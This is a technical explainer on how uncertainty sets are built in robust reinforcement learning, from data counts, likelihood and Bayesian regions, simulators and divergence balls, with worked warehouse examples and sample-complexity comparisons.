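# Data-derived and simulator-based uncertainty sets in robust reinforcement learning

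## Robust reinforcement learning and its uncertainty set

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Standard methods assume that the program will act in the same environment in which it learned. Robust reinforcement learning drops that assumption and looks for the decision rule that does best in the worst environment of a specified collection, called the uncertainty set. Its guarantees hold only for environments in that set. A set that is too small may leave out the real environment, while an overly large set leads to a rule that gives up reward in the real environment to protect against others that never occur. Researchers commonly build the set from records of how the real system behaved or by varying the settings of a simulator.

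### Markov decision processes

The usual model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each time step, a decision-maker observes the system's current state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and the system moves to its next state. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and speed, the action a command to the motors, and the reward a point for each parcel delivered. The transition kernel, or dynamics, gives the probability $P(s,a,s')$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The probabilities for one pair $(s,a)$ form a row of the kernel. "Markov" means that this row depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions.

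The quantity to maximise is the expected discounted return,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1; it gives later rewards less weight and keeps the sum finite. For a known kernel, the best return $v(s)$ from each state $s$ satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\, v(s')\,\big].$$

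In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, under the best available action. One solves the equation by dynamic programming: guess $v$, put the guess into the right-hand side to get a new guess, and repeat. Each pass reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (November 2026), gives an example with three states. From the start state, one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad state, and both of those lead back to the start. The good state gives a reward of 1, and the other two give 0. A policy that always picks the action that leads to the good state has a discounted return of $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, about 4.74 when $\gamma=0.9$.

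### The worst-case objective

In practice nobody knows the kernel exactly. The obvious course is to estimate it and optimise for the estimate. But an error in one row acts again each time the system passes through that state and action, and the return depends on products of many rows' entries, so a good policy for the estimate may be a poor one for a kernel close by. The robust objective replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$:

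$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

For each policy, find the kernel in the set that gives it the lowest expected return; then choose the policy whose lowest return is highest. The literature often describes this as a game in which the decision-maker commits to a policy and an imaginary adversary then picks the kernel. (Domain randomisation, a close relative, trains on the average over many simulator settings instead of on the worst one.)

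Suppose the uncertainty set in the three-state example contains two kernels, and a different action is right under each. A policy that tosses a coin at every visit to the start state earns about 2.37 under either kernel, which is half the maximum. A policy with memory earns about 4.29 because it tosses the coin only once, uses the next state to identify the kernel, and takes the right action from then on. The best robust policy for an arbitrary uncertainty set may therefore need to remember the past.

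For a large class of sets it need not, and a robust version of the Bellman equation holds:

$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\, v(s')\,\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the collection of rows that the uncertainty set allows for the pair $(s,a)$. The equation takes a minimum at every step, which agrees with the objective's single minimum over whole kernels.

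The row for $(s,a)$ matters only when the system is in $s$ and the policy takes $a$. If the set lets any allowed row for $(s,a)$ be combined with any allowed rows elsewhere, making this row worse never forces another row to become better. The lowest total return therefore comes from making every row as bad as possible. The worst row gives the lowest sum of the immediate reward and the value of the next state, which already includes the later worst cases. Minimizing only at the first step would leave every later transition at its estimated probabilities and miss harm that builds up over time.

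One fixed kernel attains the minimum at every step, because each pair $(s,a)$ faces the same values $v$ at every visit and so the same row is worst each time. Grand-Clément proves the stronger statement that, on sets of this class, an adversary free to pick a new row after seeing each state and action cannot push the return of a policy without memory lower than a fixed kernel can.

The idea dates back to 1973, but its modern form appeared about thirty years later. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) attached a set of possible next-state distributions to each state-action pair and proved that the main results of dynamic programming carry over if these sets satisfy a condition called rectangularity. Grand-Clément credits the model to the journal version, Iyengar (2005), and a paper by Nilim and El Ghaoui from the same year.

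### Rectangular sets and why researchers use them

An uncertainty set is rectangular if it is the product of its row sets, $\mathcal{P}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, so that the worst row can be chosen separately for every state-action pair. (Theorists call this sa-rectangular. A looser version, s-rectangular, asks for independence between states only; it too allows dynamic programming, though the best policy may then have to randomise.) The typical case starts from a nominal model $\hat P$, the kernel at the centre of the set, and allows each row to move up to a radius $\epsilon_{s,a}$ away from it:

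$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\{\,p:\ d\big(p,\hat P(s,a)\big)\le\epsilon_{s,a}\,\}.$$

The distance $d$ between two distributions may be the sum of absolute differences between their probabilities or the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

An uncertainty set is not rectangular when one unknown parameter affects the transition probabilities of several states. For example, a heavier robot brakes more slowly in every state, so the adversary cannot make the robot heavy in one aisle and light in the next.

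Rectangular sets are popular because they make the robust problem easier to compute. With them, repeated substitution into the robust Bellman equation converges at the same rate $\gamma$ as in the ordinary problem, and each pass needs only one small minimisation per state-action pair. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that without such structure the problem is strongly NP-hard, even for convex sets. No efficient general method is known for NP-hard problems, and few experts expect one.

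Computing the worst case is hard even when the policy is fixed. Grand-Clément proves this from a classic hard problem, deciding whether a network of one-way roads has a tour that visits every town once and returns to its start. Let the towns be states, each with a single action, and let the reward be 1 in the home town and 0 elsewhere. The uncertainty set contains every kernel that uses only existing roads and in which the probabilities of entering each town sum to one over all towns of origin. This last condition couples the rows of the kernel and keeps the expected time to return home to at most $n$, the number of towns. The discounted return from home therefore cannot fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and it reaches that value only if every round trip from home takes exactly $n$ steps. Some kernel in the set achieves this if and only if the tour exists, so computing the worst case for one fixed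 policy would solve the tour problem.

Papers differ slightly in how they describe what fails without rectangularity. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that contractive Bellman operators, the maps whose repeated application shrinks the error, do not exist for non-rectangular sets. Grand-Clément explains more precisely that the same map can be defined for any compact set and still contracts, but it converges to the worst-case value over the smallest rectangular set containing the original, which may be lower than the true worst case. In the three-state example, that larger set contains a kernel in which both actions lead to the bad state, so the robust return drops to zero. He also proves that the equation gives the right answer for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions only if the set is rectangular after all mixtures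 of its members are added.

Some exceptions are possible when the rewards meet extra conditions. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies r-rectangular sets, in which a few independently varying factors shape all the rows, and shows that dynamic programming still works on them.

### Three gaps between the model and the world

An uncertainty set represents a difference between the kernel used in training and the one at deployment. That difference can have at least three causes, which call for different sets.

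One source of error is limited data. The builder estimates the kernel from a finite number of recorded transitions, so the estimates differ from the true probabilities by chance. Grand-Clément introduces uncertainty sets with this case, allowing every estimated probability to be wrong by up to $\epsilon$ and adjusting $\epsilon$ for each transition to the number of times it was observed. The error shrinks as more transitions are recorded.

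A simulator can be wrong because a parameter has the wrong value or because its equations leave something out, such as the play in a worn gearbox. Unlike sampling error, this error does not shrink with more simulator runs, which only give a more precise estimate of the wrong kernel. The width of the uncertainty set must therefore be based on information from outside the simulator, such as measurements or engineering judgement.

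The remaining cause is real change between training and deployment, such as tyres wearing down or the warehouse laying a new floor. The records and the simulator may both have been accurate for the old system, and more records of it do not help. The builder needs an idea of how much the system can change.

The dynamics can also keep changing during deployment, in which case the shape of the uncertainty set matters as well as its size. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, no choice of action, and a reward of 1 whenever the system stays where it is. A single parameter sets the probability of moving to the first state rather than the second, whatever the current state. If the parameter is fixed, the return is always positive, and at $\gamma=0.9$ its lowest value is about 4.99. If the parameter can change at every step, the system can alternate between the states forever, giving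 a return of zero. A guarantee that covers every fixed value of a simulator parameter therefore may not hold when the parameter varies over time, unless the set is rectangular.

Comparisons between kinds of uncertainty set depend on which gap is meant. A radius computed from sample counts addresses error from limited data, and it would be the same whether or not the warehouse planned to change its floor. A wide range of friction values may include the new floor, but the range does not depend on how much anyone has measured.

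### Data-derived and simulator-based sets

A data-derived set is built from recorded transitions of a real or target system. Typically, one estimates a nominal model from these transitions and includes every kernel within some radius of it.

Each member of a simulator-based set is a setting of the simulator's parameters, such as mass and friction, and yields one transition kernel. Whoever builds the set chooses which parameters vary and over what ranges, and may do so without any recorded transitions from the real system.

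For both kinds of set, the formal guarantee depends on containment, meaning that the true kernel lies inside the set. If it does, the policy's real expected return cannot be lower than its minimum over the set. Grand-Clément states the guarantee for sets built from random data. If the construction captures the true kernel with probability 95%, then with probability at least 95% the optimal robust policy achieves at least its computed worst-case expected return. This assumes that the true kernel is constant and generated the data, so the guarantee covers error from limited data but no longer applies if the system has changed since. Containment is not necessary for good performance, since a policy may happen to do well under a kernel outside its set.

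Data coverage describes how well the recorded transitions include the states and actions that a policy will encounter. It is separate from containment, which is whether the uncertainty set includes the true kernel. A warehouse may have thousands of records for every aisle and speed and still end up with a set that misses the true kernel, because the builder chose too small a radius or because the floor has changed. Where there are no records, a cautious builder can admit every possible next-state distribution, which guarantees containment for those rows of the kernel. However, the worst case is then so severe that the robust policy may avoid those states and actions altogether, even if they are harmless.

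## Sets built from counts of observed transitions

The simplest data-derived set needs only a record of observed transitions and a tolerated probability of error. The builder estimates each transition's probability from how often it occurred. The number of observations and the tolerated error probability then determine the set's radius, which is how far the estimates may lie from the truth, so nobody has to choose it by hand.

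### From a trajectory to a set

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that a system passed through, $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,s_2,\dots$ As Grand-Clément explains, the policy and the transition kernel together determine how likely each trajectory is. To learn about the kernel alone, cut the trajectory into single transitions $(s,a,s')$. Let $n(s,a)$ be the number of transitions that start with the pair $(s,a)$, and $n(s,a,s')$ the number of those that end in $s'$. The visit count $n(s,a)$ depends heavily on the policy that collected the data. The next-state frequencies

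$$\hat P(s,a,s')=\frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}$$

estimate the row of the kernel for $(s,a)$, and they form the nominal model.

For example, a warehouse model might have five states and two actions. If one state-action pair has 50 visits, and the five states followed it 30, 10, 5, 5 and 0 times, the estimated row of transition probabilities is $(0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0)$. Its error is usually measured by the L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences from the true row, which ranges from 0 to 2.

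A bound on this distance takes three steps. The L1 distance between two distributions equals twice the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any group of states. For one fixed group and $n$ independent observations, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that this difference exceeds $\epsilon/2$ at no more than $e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. With $S$ states there are $2^S-2$ groups to check, since the empty group and the group of all states always agree. Adding up their chances of failure, and allowing each of the $SA$ rows a failure probability of $\delta/(SA)$, gives the radius

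$$\epsilon(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{(2^S-2)\,SA}{\delta}}.$$

The uncertainty set contains every kernel whose rows all lie within these radii of the estimates. It is rectangular and contains the true kernel with probability at least $1-\delta$. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) uses the same set with $2^S$ in place of $2^S-2$, which makes no visible difference here.

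For $S=5$, $A=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is about 8.7. The table shows the effect of the radius on the row above if the five next states have values 10, 8, 6, 4 and 0 and the frequencies stay the same as records accumulate. The expected value of the next state is 8.6 under the estimated row. The worst row in the set shifts probability equal to half the radius, the most the set allows, from the best next state to the worst.

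| Visits to the pair | L1 radius | Probability moved | Worst-case expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 5.7 |
| 500 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 7.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 8.3 |

A hundred times as much data makes the radius ten times smaller. With four visits or fewer, the formula gives a radius above 2, so the set contains every possible distribution. The same is true for a state-action pair that was never visited, and its worst case is moving to the worst state in the model with probability 1.

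The radius also grows with the number of states $S$, roughly as $\sqrt S$. With 100 states and two actions, 500 visits to a state-action pair give a radius of 0.56, about what 50 visits give with five states. Petrik and Russell point out that the total number of records must grow about quadratically with the number of states, because each pair needs more visits and there are more pairs.

To see how much of this comes from the $2^S$ term, Petrik and Russell derive a set for the case where the order of the states by value is known. Only about $S$ groups of states then matter, and the logarithm becomes $\ln(S^2A/\delta)$. In the model with 100 states, the radius at 500 visits falls from 0.56 to 0.23. Builders rarely know the order, and they offer the formula as a benchmark for the best such bounds could achieve.

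### Why a trajectory is not a set of independent samples

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of independent observations fixed in advance, but the number of visits to a state-action pair in a trajectory can depend on what happened at earlier visits.

Suppose a robot falls with probability 0.1 each time it attempts a sharp turn, and the record stops at the first fall. A record with $n$ attempts then contains exactly one fall, so the estimated probability of falling is $1/n$. Averaged over many such records, the estimate is about 0.26. If the engineers instead fixed the number of attempts beforehand and stood the robot up after each fall, the average would be 0.1.

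One remedy is to treat the next states for each pair as a long list drawn before the run begins, with each visit revealing the next item. By the Markov property, the items on a list are independent. The trajectory determines only how many items are revealed, so a bound that holds at every possible stopping point also holds at the actual one. For a record of $T$ steps, dividing $\delta$ by $T$ is enough to get such a bound. With $T=10{,}000$, the logarithm in the warehouse example rises from 8.7 to 17.9, and the radius at 500 visits rises from 0.19 to 0.27.

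Petrik and Russell assume only that each recorded next state follows the true transition probabilities, whatever policy collected the data. This assumption is too weak for their count-based set, because the inequality it relies on also requires the draws to be independent and the number of draws not to depend on their outcomes.

### Likelihood regions

The L1 construction treats each row separately. The journal article *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) instead derives a confidence region from the whole observation history at once. Wiesemann's slides, *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes*, explain the method.

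The likelihood of a kernel is the probability that it would have produced the observed history. It is a product with one factor for each action that the old policy chose and one for each transition. The factors for the policy are the same under every kernel and drop out of any comparison. Let $\hat P$ be the kernel with the highest likelihood; with no further restrictions, this is the table of observed frequencies. The region keeps every kernel whose log-likelihood falls short of the maximum by no more than a cut-off $c$. In terms of the counts, the condition is

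$$\sum_{s,a} n(s,a)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P(s,a)\,\big\|\,P(s,a)\big)\le c,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)=\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\ln\frac{\hat p(s')}{p(s')}.$$

All the rows share a single budget, so if one row of the true kernel is far from its estimate, the others must be close to theirs.

The budget $c$ follows from Wilks's theorem, a standard result on likelihood ratios. For a confidence of $1-\beta$, $c$ is half the $(1-\beta)$ quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per free parameter of the kernel. The slides omit the factor of one half. The warehouse model has ten rows with four free probabilities each, so at 95% confidence $c$ is about 27.9. With 50 visits to every pair, one row that uses the entire budget can move by an L1 distance of about 1, depending on its frequencies. If the ten rows share the budget equally, none can move by more than 0.33, whereas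 the L1 set lets all ten move by 0.59 at the same time.

This coupling makes the region non-rectangular, which causes computational difficulties. The smallest rectangular set containing it gives every row the entire budget at once, and in this example that set is wider than the L1 set.

Likelihood regions have a clearer advantage when the builder knows something about the structure of the kernel. Wiesemann starts from a structural set, the kernels that prior knowledge allows, and intersects it with the likelihood region. In his example, two transitions are known to share one unknown probability, so records of either help estimate both. A confidence region on a simulator's parameters relies on the same idea. With separate L1 bounds, data from a thousand turns in one aisle would not change the bound for turning in the next, even if the floor is identical.

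The guarantee is asymptotic. Wiesemann's theorem assumes that the old policy would visit every state-action pair infinitely often in an infinite history. Under this assumption, as the history grows, the probability that the region contains the true kernel tends to $1-\beta$, and the region shrinks towards that kernel. The theorem gives no bound for a history of fixed length, and Petrik and Russell criticize the method for this. Engineers still use such regions. For example, *A data-driven robust approach to a problem of optimal replacement in maintenance* builds both likelihood-based and Kullback–Leibler sets from data to decide when to replace a wearing machine component.

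The slides also show how much estimation error can reduce performance. In the cart-pole task, where a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the non-robust policy balanced the pole for 32.67 seconds per run without estimation errors and 4.68 seconds with them. A robust policy facing the same kind of error balanced it for 15.76 seconds, over three times as long as the non-robust policy but less than half the error-free time.

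### Bayesian credible regions

Bayesian methods treat the unknown row of transition probabilities as random. The builder chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible rows, and Bayes's rule combines it with the counts to give a posterior. The Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter for each next state, is a convenient prior because updating it only requires adding the counts to the parameters. Setting all the prior's parameters to 1 makes every row equally likely before the counts are added.

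The conference version of *Beyond Confidence Regions*, by Russel and Petrik, uses one example throughout. The true transition probabilities to three states are $(0.3, 0.2, 0.5)$, and ten recorded transitions led to those states 3, 2 and 5 times. With a Dirichlet prior with parameters $(1,1,1)$, the posterior is Dirichlet with parameters $(4,3,6)$. Its mean, $(0.31, 0.23, 0.46)$, is slightly closer to equal probabilities than the observed frequencies are.

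A credible region contains a stated share of the posterior probability. The paper centres it on the posterior mean and takes the smallest L1 radius that leaves less than $\delta/(SA)$ of the probability outside. No formula gives this radius, so one draws many rows from the posterior, sorts them by distance from the mean and reads off the required quantile. For the single row in the example, at 90% confidence, the count-based radius is about 0.9, while a normal approximation to the posterior gives a credible radius of about 0.5. Much of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality must hold for every possible row, whereas the posterior describes the spread for rows that fit these counts.

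Bayesian regions need no correction for trajectories. The posterior depends on the transitions that occurred and is the same whether the number of visits was fixed in advance or the record ended with a fall. However, the guarantee depends on the prior. A 95% credible region contains the true kernel with 95% probability if the prior is right, whereas a 95% L1 set contains it in at least 95% of repeated data collections, whatever the kernel is. If the prior gives too little weight to slippery floors, the credible region will be too small for a slippery warehouse, at least until the counts outweigh the prior.

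### Updating the set during learning

These constructions take a finished dataset, whereas Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, rebuild the set while the agent is still acting. They give each row a Dirichlet prior and, at every episode, add the new transitions to the counts and move the centre of the set to the new posterior mean. The radius stays fixed because finding the smallest credible radius every time would take too much computation. The set therefore moves as new data arrive but does not shrink, and its radius no longer corresponds to a constant confidence level.

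The URBE method also keeps the program from settling too early on a cautious policy. For every action, it computes the worst-case value over the current uncertainty set and an upper bound on the posterior variance of that value. The bound includes a term proportional to $1/n(s,a)$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of recorded transitions from state $s$ under action $a$. The program adds random noise with variance equal to this bound to each worst-case value and takes the action with the highest total, so it sometimes tries actions with few records.

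Derman and colleagues tested URBE on a problem with seven states. A safe action always leads to a reward of 0.14. Three risky actions lead either to a reward of 1 or to nothing, and the experimenters set the probability of the reward to 0.001, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 in turn. A policy that was robust over a fixed set covering all these changes always took the safe action. Over ten runs, URBE collected more reward than a non-robust method with the same kind of exploration.

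The update pools data from all earlier episodes into the posterior, a weakness that this small test may not expose. If a transition has probability 0.8 for 900 visits and 0.1 for the next 100, the estimate is still about 0.73. The true row is then at an L1 distance of about 1.25 from the centre, well outside any set of moderate radius.

In the paper's larger experiments, Derman and colleagues kept the exploration bonus but used a fixed set of 15 sampled parameter values, instead of updating the set, so that the method would work with neural networks. In cart-pole, they sampled 15 pole lengths around a nominal 0.75 and changed the length to 1.25 during training. The program with the bonus recovered its reward, while a standard robust program with a fixed set did not fully recover. This result supports the bonus but is not evidence about re-centred sets.

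### A safe bound without containment

Containment guarantees a lower bound on the real return, but Petrik and Russell argue that the bound needs less. Let $\hat v$ be the value function that the robust Bellman equation produces, and let $p^*$ be the true row for a pair $(s,a)$. The worst-case return is a valid lower bound whenever

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\hat v(s')\ \le\ \sum_{s'}p^*(s')\,\hat v(s')$$

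for every state and the action that the policy takes there. If one robust update at $\hat v$ is no more optimistic than the true update, repeating the true update can only raise the values, and it ends at the policy's real return. Containment guarantees the inequality for all conceivable value functions at once. The bound needs it for only one of them.

Suppose that, in the earlier row with posterior parameters $(4,3,6)$, the third state is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. The expected value of the next state is then the probability of the third state, which exceeds 0.29 with posterior probability 90%. An uncertainty set containing only the row $(0.41, 0.30, 0.29)$ therefore gives a lower bound that holds with 90% probability, although that row is almost certainly not the true one. The credible region with radius 0.5 allows the probability of the third state to fall to about 0.21, so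 its bound is lower than a 90% guarantee requires.

Because $\hat v$ and the set depend on each other, Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, starts with a guessed value function and constructs the smallest L1 ball that is safe for it. It then solves the robust problem and checks whether the ball is also safe for the resulting value function. If not, it adds that function to a list, constructs a ball that is safe for every function on the list, and tries again. The loop may never end, so the implementation falls back on credible regions after 100 rounds.

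The argument depends on the Bayesian setting, where the data are given, so $\hat v$ is fixed and only the true kernel is random. In a guarantee over repeated datasets, $\hat v$ would vary with the data, and Russel and Petrik state that RSVF does not work for such guarantees.

The experiments used datasets generated from a known kernel to measure the gap between each method's lower bound and the true optimal return. The simplest test had a single transition to one of five states worth 1 to 5, a uniform Dirichlet prior, a 95% confidence level and 200 simulated datasets for each sample size. Credible regions gave a smaller gap than the Hoeffding sets, and RSVF gave a smaller one still. The bounds from the Hoeffding sets and the credible regions never exceeded the true return, while RSVF's bound exceeded it in 5% of cases, the rate a 95% guarantee allows. Using the mean kernel with no uncertainty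 set gave the smallest gap but offered no meaningful protection.

The advantage of Bayesian sets over Hoeffding sets depends on the prior. In an inventory problem whose prior encoded normally distributed demand with an unknown mean, credible regions did much better than Hoeffding sets. In 100 repetitions of RiverSwim, a standard test problem, with an uninformative prior, credible regions did only slightly better than Hoeffding sets, while RSVF did clearly better than both. None of the robust methods violated its guarantee in RiverSwim, so even RSVF was more cautious than necessary.

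The one-transition problems in these tests favour the Bayesian methods because the true row came from the same prior that the methods used. The tests also favour the Hoeffding sets, because Petrik and Russell tightened them by treating any transition absent from the data as impossible. A next state with probability 0.02 has a 36% chance of being absent from 50 records, so this assumption can easily exclude the true kernel.

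### How small the radius can be in offline learning

Offline reinforcement learning computes a policy from a fixed dataset. Wang, Xiong and Zou (2024), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much data it takes to learn a robust policy whose real return is within $\varepsilon$ of a good policy's. They too do not require the uncertainty set to contain the true transition model, and they aim for a near-optimal policy rather than a safe lower bound.

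Their baseline is a set of the kind described above, with an L1-type radius that grows as $\sqrt{S/n}$ and is meant to contain the true kernel with high probability. Ignoring logarithms, it needs on the order of $S^2C/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ transitions, where $C$ measures data coverage. Their improved set replaces the L1 distance with the chi-squared divergence and drops the factor $S$ from the radius:

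$$\sum_{s'}\frac{\big(q(s')-\hat P(s,a,s')\big)^2}{\hat P(s,a,s')}\ \le\ \frac{48}{n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4SAN}{(1-\gamma)\delta}.$$

Here $q$ is a candidate row and $N$ is the total number of transitions. The number of transitions required falls to the order of $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$, a reduction by a factor of $S/(1-\gamma)$, which is 50 in the warehouse example with $\gamma=0.9$. This order matches a known lower bound, so no method can improve on it.

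The smaller radius works because an error in a row matters only through its effect on the expected value of the next state. The sampling error of this single number scales with the standard deviation of the values divided by $\sqrt n$, regardless of the number of states. The worst case over a chi-squared ball lowers the expected value by an amount of nearly the same form, so the radius does not need to be larger to cover errors in individual probabilities that do not affect the expected value.

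Several assumptions support the theorem. The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the rewards are deterministic and lie between 0 and 1. The recorded state-action pairs are independent draws from one fixed distribution $\mu$, which sidesteps the problem with trajectories. Coverage enters through

$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{\min\{d(s,a),\,1/S\}}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $d(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that the comparison policy spends in the pair. $C$ must be finite, so the data must include every pair that this policy visits but may leave out others. If the data cover all pairs uniformly, $C$ is at most $A$. The dataset must also exceed a minimum size that depends on the rarest recorded pair. For uniform data this minimum is of order $SA^2/(1-\gamma)$, or 200 transitions in the warehouse example before an unspecified constant.

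For small models, the new set is no smaller than the baseline set. With 5,000 visits to each of the ten warehouse pairs and the same $\delta$ and $\gamma$, the chi-squared radius is 0.19, which permits an L1 distance of up to about 0.44. The Hoeffding radius is 0.06. Wang and colleagues remark that their improved set is a subset of the baseline set, but with their published constants this requires several hundred states. Their result is about how the data requirement grows, and the published radius does not help someone building a small model.

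The set also excludes next states that never followed the pair in the data, because giving them any positive probability makes the divergence infinite. In the row with counts 30, 10, 5, 5 and 0, the fifth state gets zero probability even in the worst case, however bad that state is. The set includes every possible distribution only when the pair has no visits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the set may not contain the true kernel and that its worst-case value may not be a conservative estimate of the real return.

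They tested the method on a random problem with 30 states and 20 actions and on Frozen Lake, in which an agent must cross a four-by-four grid without falling into holes. They added data 40 transitions at a time. The data either contained all actions equally often or came half from the optimal policy and half from a single randomly chosen action. Over ten runs, the robust method found the optimal policy with less data than planning on the estimated kernel alone, which sometimes settled on a worse policy. It did about as well as an established method that subtracts a penalty from the rewards of rarely recorded state-action pairs.

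## Sets with an estimated centre and a chosen radius

In most recent theoretical work, only the centre of the set comes from data. The designer chooses a distance and a radius $\rho$, estimates the nominal kernel $P^0$ from samples, and allows every row within $\rho$ of the corresponding row of the estimate $\hat P$. In count-based sets, the radius also comes from recorded transitions.

More samples bring $\hat P$ closer to $P^0$ but don't change the radius $\rho$, which represents how far the system at deployment may differ from the system that produced the samples. In *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe the radius as a model parameter, not as a claim that a ball around the estimate contains $P^0$.

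With few samples, the ball may well not contain $P^0$. In the five-state warehouse, the Hoeffding bound guarantees that half the L1 error is below 0.1 only after about 435 visits to every state-action pair. A designer who chooses a radius of 0.1 on that scale but has only 50 visits per pair cannot be sure that the ball contains even the system that produced the data.

The samples may also come from a simulator. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, treat the simulator as the nominal model and draw next states from it, so $\rho$ has to cover the simulator's errors.

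### Four distances and the next states they allow

Let $p$ be the nominal row for a state-action pair and $q$ a candidate row. Total variation, $\mathrm{TV}(q,p)$, is half the L1 distance between $q$ and $p$. The chi-square divergence is the sum of their squared differences, each divided by $p(s')$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence here is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, with the candidate row first. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must move to turn $p$ into $q$, so it requires a distance between states, such as metres along an aisle.

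Chi-square sets and KL sets of this form exclude every next state with zero probability under the nominal kernel, whatever the radius, whereas total variation and Wasserstein sets allow such states.

Suppose the nominal probabilities of three next states are $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$ and their values are $(10, 5, 0)$. The nominal mean is 9. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the worst-case distribution moves probability 0.1 from the best state to the third state and lowers the mean to 8. Within a KL set, probability can only move from the first state to the second, so the worst-case mean never falls below 5. The table gives the worst-case mean for several radii. For the Wasserstein column, the three states lie on a line, one unit apart.

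| Radius | Total variation | Chi-square | KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Lowest at any radius | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The same radius allows different amounts of change depending on how distance is measured. A total variation radius of 1 allows every distribution, while the chi-square set reaches its minimum of 5 only at radius 4.

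The order of the arguments in the KL divergence also matters. Wiesemann's likelihood region puts the estimate first, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)$, which allows unseen next states to have positive probability. In the example, a radius of 0.1 allows the third state a probability of up to about 0.095.

Because the centre is estimated from samples, KL and chi-square sets also exclude next states that are possible under the nominal kernel but do not appear in the samples.

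### How many samples the centre needs

The standard theorems concern how many samples are needed to learn a policy whose worst-case return over the set around the true $P^0$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. They assume that $\rho$ is large enough for the deployed system.

Panaganti and Kalathil's algorithm draws $N$ next states for every state-action pair, estimates the centre from the observed frequencies, and repeatedly applies the robust Bellman equation. It needs a generative model, meaning a sampler that can be queried at any pair, so the data cover every pair by assumption. The state and action sets are finite, and the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1.

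In ordinary reinforcement learning, the estimated mean value of the next state is right on average because it is linear in the estimated transition row. The worst case over a ball is not linear in that row, so its estimate can be biased as well as noisy. Panaganti and Kalathil handle this bias by bounding the error for all possible value functions at once, which introduces an extra factor of $S$, the number of states.

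*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reviews the later improvements and adds its own for KL sets. The table gives the total number of samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. $A$ is the number of actions, and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel. Without robustness, the number is of order $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$, which no method can improve on.

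| Set | Panaganti and Kalathil | Later upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\min\{\frac1\rho,\frac1{1-\gamma}\}$ |
| Chi-square | $\frac{(1+2\rho)S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\big(1+\frac{\max\{\rho,\sqrt\rho\}}{1-\gamma}\big)$ |
| KL, $\rho<1$ | $\frac{S^2A\,e^{1/(1-\gamma)}}{\rho^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\big(1+\min\{e^{\rho/p_{\min}},\frac{\sqrt\rho}{p_{\min}},\frac1{p_{\min}}\}+\frac{\sqrt\rho}{1-\gamma}\big)$ |

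With total variation, a larger radius makes learning easier. From every state, the set allows probability $\rho$ to shift to the worst state, so the values of different states can differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\rho))$. At $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is 10 when $\rho=0$ and 5.3 when $\rho=0.1$. A narrower range of values takes fewer samples to estimate.

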